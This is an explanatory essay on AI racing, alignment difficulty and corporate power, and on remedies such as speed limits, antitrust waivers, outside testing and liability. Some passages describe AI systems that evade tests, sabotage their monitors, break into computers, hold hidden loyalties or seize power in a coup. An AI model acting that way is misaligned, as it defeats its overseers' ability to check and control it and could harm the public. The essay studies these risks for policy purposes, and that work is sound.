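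Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, describes another part of this outlook, in which an AI system better than people at AI research could improve itself, and the improved version would be better still at making improvements. If this happened quickly, developers would have little time to learn from systems of intermediate ability. None of these steps depends on who funds the work, so a charity using the same methods would face the same problem.

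The book's critics don't accept that it proves its case. A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evidence could hardly count against such predictions. They have a commercial interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, but their objection can be judged separately from that interest.

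Other researchers have thought the problem hard but solvable. In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team at OpenAI that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They said they might not succeed but were optimistic that a concentrated effort could do it, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That was a serious loss if they were right about the difficulty, though on Yudkowsky and Soares's view even four uninterrupted years would probably not have been enough.

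Anthropic has described three possibilities for how hard alignment will be, without committing to one. Somewhat extended versions of existing methods may be nearly sufficient. Alignment may be achievable, but only with a great deal of scientific and engineering work. Or it may be practically impossible. How much racing matters depends on which of these is true. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a racing developer allows two years for safety research before it deploys a superhuman system, and an unhurried one allows six.

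| Safety research needed | Racing developer (2 years) | Unhurried developer (6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Aligned | Aligned |
| 4 years | Misaligned | Aligned |
| 30 years | Misaligned | Misaligned |

Racing changes the outcome only if alignment work takes four years. Someone who gives that case a 60% chance, and the easy and 30-year cases 20% each, should think that racing raises the chance of misalignment from 20% to 80%. A pessimist might give the 30-year case 95% and the four-year case 4%, in which case racing raises the chance from 95% to 99%. An optimist might give the easy case 90%, the four-year case 8% and the 30-year case 2%. Racing then raises the chance from 2% to 10%, which makes misalignment five times as likely but adds only eight percentage points.

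The bottom row of the table assumes that the unhurried developer will deploy after six years whatever it has found. It might instead see that the problem remains unsolved and wait. Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole world to stop for this reason, and racing is still important under their view. When alignment is very hard, a few extra months of testing make little difference, but competition also makes it hard for anyone to refuse to build the system at all. If developers without rivals would reliably refuse, racing could be the main cause of disaster even in the hardest case.

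Removing the profit motive probably wouldn't be enough to stop a race to build dangerous AI. The atomic bomb project of the Second World War began largely from fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned that Germany had given up, and he left because he no longer had a reason to take part. Most of his colleagues stayed. They were close to success, and their government had found another use for the weapon. The bomb did what its makers intended, so this isn't a case of misalignment, but it shows that a project without shareholders can also be hard to stop after its original justification has disappeared.

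A developer would also have to recognise that it had failed. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that passed standard tests and still misbehaved in other situations, so an unhurried developer could sincerely conclude that its system was ready when it was not. More time would help little unless the researchers spent it inventing better tests instead of repeating the ones they had.

### When the system obeys

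Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thinks AI could gradually corrode democracy even if alignment succeeds and every system does what its developer intends. He is a lawyer and programmer whose writing turned up in the data used to train AI models. He thinks AI could do this by strengthening the existing tendency for capital to accumulate in few hands, without any malicious user or malfunction, and even while most people's material lives improve.

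Brennan and colleagues go further and argue that AI strengthens the companies that own it whether or not it works well, and they think it often doesn't. They point to more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice. An applicant turned down by such a system may not know it exists, and usually can't find out how it reached its conclusion or challenge the result. This gives the organisation using the system power over the applicant.

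This evidence concerns things that have already happened, so it is firmer than any forecast about superhuman AI. But many of the systems also made mistakes, so it doesn't cleanly show what aligned systems would do. A more accurate system would wrongly reject fewer people. It wouldn't help an applicant who wants to dispute the rule the bank had it apply, and that part of the complaint is about power alone.

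The most extreme case is a coup. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove an obstacle to seizing power. A general or president who wants to rule illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. Obedient AI systems could do their work instead. Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would raise the risk: AI systems loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties that a developer builds into systems used by others, and a few people having exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. The head of an AI company could be well placed to secure all three.

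Brennan and colleagues would probably think this account overstates AI's capabilities. They treat the industry's talk of AGI as a myth that serves the companies, and describe the companies' power as inflated and open to challenge. The two accounts differ on what AI can do, or soon will, but both describe power that doesn't depend on a system disobeying its owner.

Solving alignment could make the danger of a coup worse. An executive who can't be sure that a system will follow orders takes a risk in using it against a government, much as a plotter does who relies on an unwilling army. Reliable obedience removes that risk. Let a be the chance that the most powerful system obeys its owner, g the chance that an owner with an obedient system uses it to seize power, and m the chance that a disobedient system seizes power for itself. The total chance that someone or something does so is

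ag + (1 − a)m

Suppose researchers raise a, the chance that machines obey their owners, from 50% to 90%, and m, the chance that disobedient machines seize power, is 40%. If g, the chance that owners of obedient machines seize power, is 10%, the total danger falls from 25% to 13%, although the owners' part of it rises from 5% to 9%. If g is 60%, the total rises from 50% to 58%. Better alignment therefore reduces the combined danger as long as owners are less likely to seize power than disobedient machines are. These figures are invented, and the total counts both outcomes as equally bad. Someone who thinks dictatorship is better than extinction would want more alignment even when the total rises.

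The formula also treats the two routes as separate, but they may be connected. One participant in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* remarked that if the AI handed power back to the plotter after a coup, that would at least suggest alignment was working. But the commenter thought an attempted coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to seize control and couldn't easily have people monitor it at the same time. On this view, a system that only appears loyal is especially dangerous when its owner is ambitious.

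All this concerns alignment to the owner's wishes. A system that refuses illegal orders, even from the developer's own chief executive, would still be aligned if the developer intended it to refuse, and it would be less useful for a coup. Successful alignment research lets developers build either a system that obeys its owner or one that refuses illegal orders, but it doesn't determine which they will choose.

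Removing companies wouldn't remove the danger either. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares several ways of organising the work, including regulated private enterprise and a project run by the American government alone. It lists a lower risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship as one advantage of an international project over the American one, because several countries would limit the power of any single member. A government with an obedient AI system and no partners could do to its citizens what critics fear from a company, and it might matter little to those citizens that the power belonged to a state.

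### Four possible worlds

Profit-driven racing and alignment can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. The examples are hypothetical.

| | AI is misaligned | AI is aligned to its owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies race for profit** | A company skips a month of testing to match a rival's launch, and its agent breaks into strangers' computers | A company wins the race with an obedient system, replaces its customers' staff and uses the profits to defeat new laws |
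| **No profit-driven race** | A publicly funded laboratory with no rivals trains a system by a method it doesn't understand, and the system sabotages its monitors | A monopolist dictates terms to every business that depends on its obedient system |

The bridging argument describes the top left cell. Jose and Stastny's experiments are a small, deliberate version of the bottom left. Doctorow's hospital is a modest example of the right-hand column, since a system that helps a hospital dismiss nine of its ten radiologists is working as intended.

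The table shows that either danger can exist without the other, but such cases may be rare. The most capable AI now comes from companies in fierce competition, so the top row describes the present better than the bottom row. How the danger divides between the top row's two cells depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows.

The columns can also be less distinct than they look. Suppose that a chief executive secretly has engineers train a system to put his interests ahead of the company's. The system does what he intended, but not what the board, the other developers and the customers intended. Whether it is aligned depends on whose intentions count as the developer's. The hidden loyalty would look like misalignment to those who found it, but to the executive it would be a tool for gaining power.

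### What "one problem" could mean

People who say that corporate power and misaligned AI are one problem may mean that the two have the same cause, work by the same mechanism, do the same harm or could be fixed by the same remedy. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, for instance, but the two illnesses damage the body differently and need different treatment. Whether the dangers of AI share a remedy depends on the policy, but the other three claims can be judged from the cases above.

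Corporate power and misaligned AI partly share a cause, the pursuit of profit, but neither requires it. The hope of dominating a vast market gives companies a reason to race, and whoever wins also gains power over other people. National rivalry or a founder's fear of a careless competitor can also drive a race, and a monopolist can hold great power without racing.

The shared cause can easily be made so broad that it explains very little. In a discussion of *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, one participant argued that problems in AI safety and farmed animal welfare, and some in global health, all stem from bad economic incentives. That could be true, and useful to people building a political coalition. But it would link misaligned AI to factory farming as closely as to corporate power, and few people would assign the same experts to AI safety and animal welfare.

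The two dangers start in different ways. An AI system becomes misaligned when training gives it a goal or habit that its developers didn't intend and fail to remove. A company gains power when people depend on its product, lose their bargaining position or can't get a law passed against its wishes. An engineer could fix the training fault without reducing the company's power, and the model could stay misaligned even if a court broke up the company.

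The two dangers work in more similar ways as AI becomes more capable. An AI that can run a coup for its owner has most of the abilities it would need to run one for itself. In both cases, the coup succeeds because people can no longer obstruct it by refusing to work. The remaining difference is whether a person or the AI made the plan. The problems with today's hiring software and flattering chatbots do not resemble each other in this way.

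Lovely's phrase "dystopia or doom" suggests two distinct harms, both terrible. In either case, most people lose their say in decisions that govern their lives. A worker might describe that loss of freedom in similar words whether the machines in charge obeyed a company or nobody. But a company's rule has a human ruler, who needs at least some people to survive and who may be persuaded, overthrown or outlived. A misaligned system might have no use for people at all. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that it would kill everyone, including the company's owners, which is a different harm from being poor or powerless.

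## Which remedies would reduce both dangers?

A few policies might reduce the dangers of both corporate power and misaligned AI. Others reduce one danger and increase the other, so the two are not a single problem.

### A speed limit for every company

The most direct remedy for racing is a rule on speed that applies to every company. In Gan's three-company model, the rule that suits the companies best lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, but it stretches development over nearly six years, and few governments would order that. A milder rule, which can delay the most advanced AI by no more than a year, still lowers the risk in the model to 47%.

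A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule binding all three would. If one company adopts the pace of the ideal rule and the others choose their own, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the same rule would bring if it bound all three. With moderate restraint, where a company cuts its share to 10%, the risk is 68% if one company does so alone and 52% if all three have to.

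If one company slows down, its rivals might speed up. Gan finds that their response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each company keeps whoever wins. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times as large, and speed up if it is less than that. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model is more encouraging. It suggests that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Rivals would not have this reason to slow down if they expected the company to change its mind.

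A common rule does less to reduce corporate power. It moves one important decision, how fast to develop AI, from executives to a government that voters can remove. But if every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead and people still depend on its products.

A rule made in one country also does not bind foreign companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers, were just over four months behind the leading closed American models in September 2026. Many of the open models are Chinese. A one-year delay in the United States alone could therefore end American companies' lead, unless Chinese developers rely on American progress for much of their own.

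### What companies and their staff have asked for

Much of the pressure for a common rule has come from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from industry employees, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so that the evaluators could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step and asked governments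 to require it of the other companies.

The bridging argument depends on the assumption that extra time would make AI safer, which Amodei also defended. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. In his view, current models show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong, so another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is one executive's judgement, but it explains why time lost to racing might matter more now than in 2023.

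On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives more detail on the first two. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test it, and a regulator could ban its release. Amodei also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wanted the government to be able to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily.

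A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, which limits the pace of development, their proposal limits how capable systems may become. A cap would remove the reward for going beyond it, but companies could still race to reach it.

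*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The Business Times was more hopeful about legislation because Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and the public was increasingly worried about AI.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Companies that obey a speed limit set by law are much safer legally than companies that agree on one among themselves. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements without asking about their effects, including those to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. Courts judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

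A pact to slow down AI could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight thinks that if a court saw it as a naked restriction, with no joint project behind it, even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. The firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and AI companies would have to make a similar argument.

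Holland & Knight expects a court to view an agreement more favorably if the companies fund safety research together but each sets its own timetable. But such an agreement does little to reduce racing, because each company is still free to hurry.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection. The US Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that courts must automatically apply the rule of reason to joint ventures covered by the Act, and to covered standards organisations when they develop standards. Those that notify the government can also limit the damages they might owe, which are normally three times the victim's loss. Neither provision makes an agreement legal. AI companies could probably use the Act to develop a shared test for misalignment, but a pact not to train new models before a certain date is harder to describe as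 a joint venture.

Amodei anticipated the problem in September and suggested that the government could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours.

An antitrust waiver could reduce racing, because it would let companies make a promise together that none would make alone. But it would also let the most powerful companies in the industry decide together how soon everyone else gets better products. Gan thinks competition policy can treat agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim to show that an exemption would be harmless. A narrow waiver, with officials present at every meeting, would be less risky than general permission to talk.

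Any speed limit also needs a way to detect cheating, since a company that advances in secret still improves its chance of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, at least in companies that let them in. If the evaluators reported advances promptly, they would also shorten the time those advances stay hidden, which is what undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

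### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the four layers of oversight that each company agreed to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
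- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or require them to publish their audit results, though its text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the four steps into law. Gan, citing the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The companies may therefore have taken on some legal risk without slowing the race.

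In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race at all, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. For the same reason, companies would break a voluntary promise to go slowly. Real companies have sometimes behaved better, as when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026. But earlier that year, Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, citing its rivals.

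The accord does little about corporate power, because the companies write the standards and can leave whenever they like. An outspoken auditor or a strong board committee might still restrain a reckless chief executive.

### Tests that can stop a model

Governments could make outside testing compulsory. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a presidential order that sets up a voluntary process for developers to submit models to federal agencies 30 days before release.

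Tests that only make companies work harder on safety reduce the risk less than one might expect. Gan calculates what happens if every company must raise the share of its computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%. If companies kept using 50% for capability, the paper's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%. But when systems are safer, rushing does a company less harm, so companies raise the capability share to 75% and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

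A tester with the power to block an AI model would also slow the race. The AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied several of Gan's inputs, considered a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. It judged that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan's model uses that estimate as an input, so its results don't confirm it.

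Whoever chooses the tester strongly influences the result, as the Chilean vehicle inspections suggest. Ties between AI companies and their evaluators also cause suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's work, gets some of its funding from a foundation whose cofounder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and neither arrangement shows that an evaluator has been lenient. A government could avoid the problem by assigning testers to companies and paying the testers from a common fund.

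This kind of testing would limit corporate power as well as misalignment, since a company could no longer decide alone that its product was safe enough for everyone else. But small companies may not be able to afford the tests, which would leave the large ones with fewer competitors.

### Making companies pay for harm

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) questions whether preventing another Hugging Face break-in requires a global agreement on speed. It recommends stricter containment of tests, rapid reporting of incidents and full civil liability for negligent releases.

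Liability works well for accidents in which the victim can identify the company responsible and the company can afford to pay. It also gives outsiders some power over a company whose products they never chose to use. They may still struggle to use that power, because a large company can afford a long lawsuit and most victims can't.

Liability is weaker against a catastrophe because a company can't lose more than it owns. Even perfect liability, which would make each company account for all the damage its speed does to the industry, would leave a 33% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model. It would also require a company to compensate its rivals after a disaster that had destroyed both it and them.

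A law could require companies to insure themselves for more than they are worth. The insurer would then have a financial reason to inspect their work. But no insurer could cover a loss of a trillion dollars, so the required coverage would have to be far less than the worst possible losses.

### Breaking up, merging and switching

The two concerns conflict most over competition policy. Splitting a frontier company in two would reduce its power but add a competitor, which in Gan's main model raises the chance of catastrophe, while a merger would have the opposite effects.

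Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help. Their finding about giving companies more resources also implies that limits on computing power make AGI safer above the critical number of companies, but can make it more dangerous below that number, because companies then cut safety spending along with everything else. Nobody knows whether the industry is now above or below that number.

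Dziuda told the University of Chicago that governments could combine the two policies by limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford to work on safety. This might well reduce the risk of misalignment, but critics of corporate power would see a protected group of companies receiving public support.

The American government has so far shown little interest in breaking up or combining AI companies. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, called it a blessing that at least five frontier companies were overtaking one another every week. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that he saw no problem with concentration. In the race models, however, this kind of close competition is a source of danger.

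Some competition policies don't add a competitor. A court could separate a company's AI business from its search engine or cloud service. Governments could make it easier for customers to switch providers. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, which opposes concentrated corporate power, recommends requiring AI products to work with rivals' products so that companies can't lock customers in.

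If customers could switch between AI companies more easily, each company would have less power over them. Easier switching might also slow the race, because an early lead would be worth less. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on a company's chance of winning the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model, companies with untested systems wait to release them when releasing first gives no lasting share of the market.

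Neither model includes a rule on switching. Companies might respond to such a rule by releasing AI models more often to win customers back, and the leader could still use its best AI model to build the next one. But a switching rule is one of the few remedies that reduce the power the winner would gain, and with it part of the reason to race.

### A public developer

A government could also build advanced AI itself and put safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve the outcome by providing a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to be more careful. According to the University of Chicago, Switzerland is pursuing something similar.

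The public developer would still be a competitor, and private companies might hurry to beat it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 25% if a private company reaches AGI first and 5% if the public developer does. If the public developer has a one-in-four chance of winning and the private companies don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls from 25% to 20%. But if they hurry and their risk rises above about 32%, the overall risk is higher than it would have been without the public developer.

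A public AI developer's instructions matter as much as its ownership. If politicians ordered it to beat China, it would join the race with a government's budget. If it gave citizens and businesses an alternative to private companies, it would weaken those companies' hold over them, but it would give the state more power.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that complete openness could end the race. In this version of the model, every company immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable, so no company can get ahead and speed no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each company's research also moves the whole industry forward, so the company faces all the extra danger it creates. The companies then slow down to the pace the ideal common rule would set.

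Gan has three reservations. If companies publish late, each discovery still gives its owner a head start. If they keep some research private, they have a reason to race on it. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, can read whatever the companies publish. Companies would also need someone to enforce the arrangement, because each would gain by hiding its best discovery while reading everyone else's.

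Openness would reduce corporate power by sharing knowledge with smaller companies, universities and critics, but it also helps people who want to misuse AI. If companies published the models themselves, as open-weight developers do, anyone could alter them. Tom's Hardware reports that people have removed the tendency to refuse dangerous requests from some open models. Publishing safety research has fewer of these drawbacks, but it wouldn't end the race.

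### Protection or relief?

The companies asking for rules might benefit from them. Von Thun told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the companies' views on safety were genuine. But he also considered the companies vulnerable, because they spend huge sums and have little to stop cheaper rivals from taking their customers. He warned against letting them "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for pacing suspicious, since Chinese open models were undercutting American ones on price.

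Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes a standard way for a company to profit from regulation, which is to accept an expensive duty and then ask the state to impose it on rivals less able to afford it. The article recalls the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the shops were shut. Il Foglio argues that Amodei plays both roles. Fudenberg and Koh list Doctorow among those who have warned that government intervention could protect established companies, so some critics of corporate power oppose a leading remedy for racing.

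Bueno de Mesquita's explanation is that common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This doesn't require companies to be generous or to want anyone excluded. By Gan's formulas, a racing company can expect about 24% of what it would be worth if the most advanced AI arrived safely today. Under the ideal common rule, with the same number of competitors, it can expect about 79%.

Both explanations assume self-interest, so a company's private estimate of the danger would be a better test than its sincerity. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the same calculation gives 72% for racing and 85% under the rule, so the company has much less to gain from relief. If internal documents described the danger as small, protection would be the more likely motive.

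The details of a law would also help show whether a company supporting it seeks relief or protection. A company seeking relief needs the law to bind its closest rivals, and has little reason to care whether it covers a start-up with ten employees. A company seeking protection would want the start-up to pay for the same tests and licences. Lobbying records showing which exemptions each company supported or tried to remove would therefore be better evidence than its public statements.

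Il Foglio's article on vices and virtues suggests judging a company's commitments by how much they burden the company itself. It considers a commitment to admit outside evaluators credible, because doing so is expensive and risks embarrassment, but it doubts demands that bind competitors. The test is useful but too strict, because a company that feared falling behind if it slowed down alone would also demand that its rivals slow down. A waiting period before companies use their newest models for research would probably burden the leader most, so the leader's support for one is more credible than a follower's. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI both support tighter controls on chip exports to China, which burden them little and restrict foreign competitors. A government that slowed its own companies might still want such controls for security.

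The timing of Amodei's proposals is mixed evidence on whether commercial interest motivated them. He recommended testing and auditing to the Senate in 2023, before cheap Chinese models seriously threatened Anthropic's business, but he didn't propose pacing until September 2026, by which time the threat was serious.

Share prices might eventually help show whether large companies support a strict law for protection from smaller rivals or for relief from the race. If the law offers protection, then as it becomes more likely, large companies should gain value and smaller rivals should lose it, whereas if it offers relief, every company in the race should gain. Few frontier companies are listed on a stock exchange, so investors' reactions provide little evidence so far.

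The table gives the likely effects of each remedy. "Model" means a result from a formal model, "evidence" means observed behaviour, and "judgement" means an inference that nobody has tested directly.

| Remedy | Effect on racing | Effect on corporate power |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule on speed | Slows it greatly if it binds everyone (model) | Takes the choice of pace from executives but preserves the leaders' positions (judgement) |
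| Mandatory outside testing | Leaves the incentive to race, though risk falls (model); slows it if testers can block models (judgement) | Limits it if companies can't choose their testers (judgement, with evidence from vehicle inspections) |
| Liability | Makes companies more careful about harm they can pay for, but less so about catastrophe (model) | Gives victims some power (judgement) |
| Splitting a frontier company | Speeds it up (model) | Reduces it (judgement) |
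| Merging frontier companies | Slows it (model) | Increases it (judgement) |
| Easier switching for customers | Slows it if a lead becomes less valuable (judgement, based on a model) | Reduces it (judgement) |
| Public developer | Slows it if the developer is cautious (model); speeds it up if the developer tries to win (judgement) | Reduces it but adds to state power (judgement) |
| Immediate publication of all findings | Ends it in theory (model) | Reduces it (judgement) |
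| Voluntary pledges | Slow it little (model); companies have paused briefly but also withdrawn a pledge (evidence) | Barely change it (judgement) |
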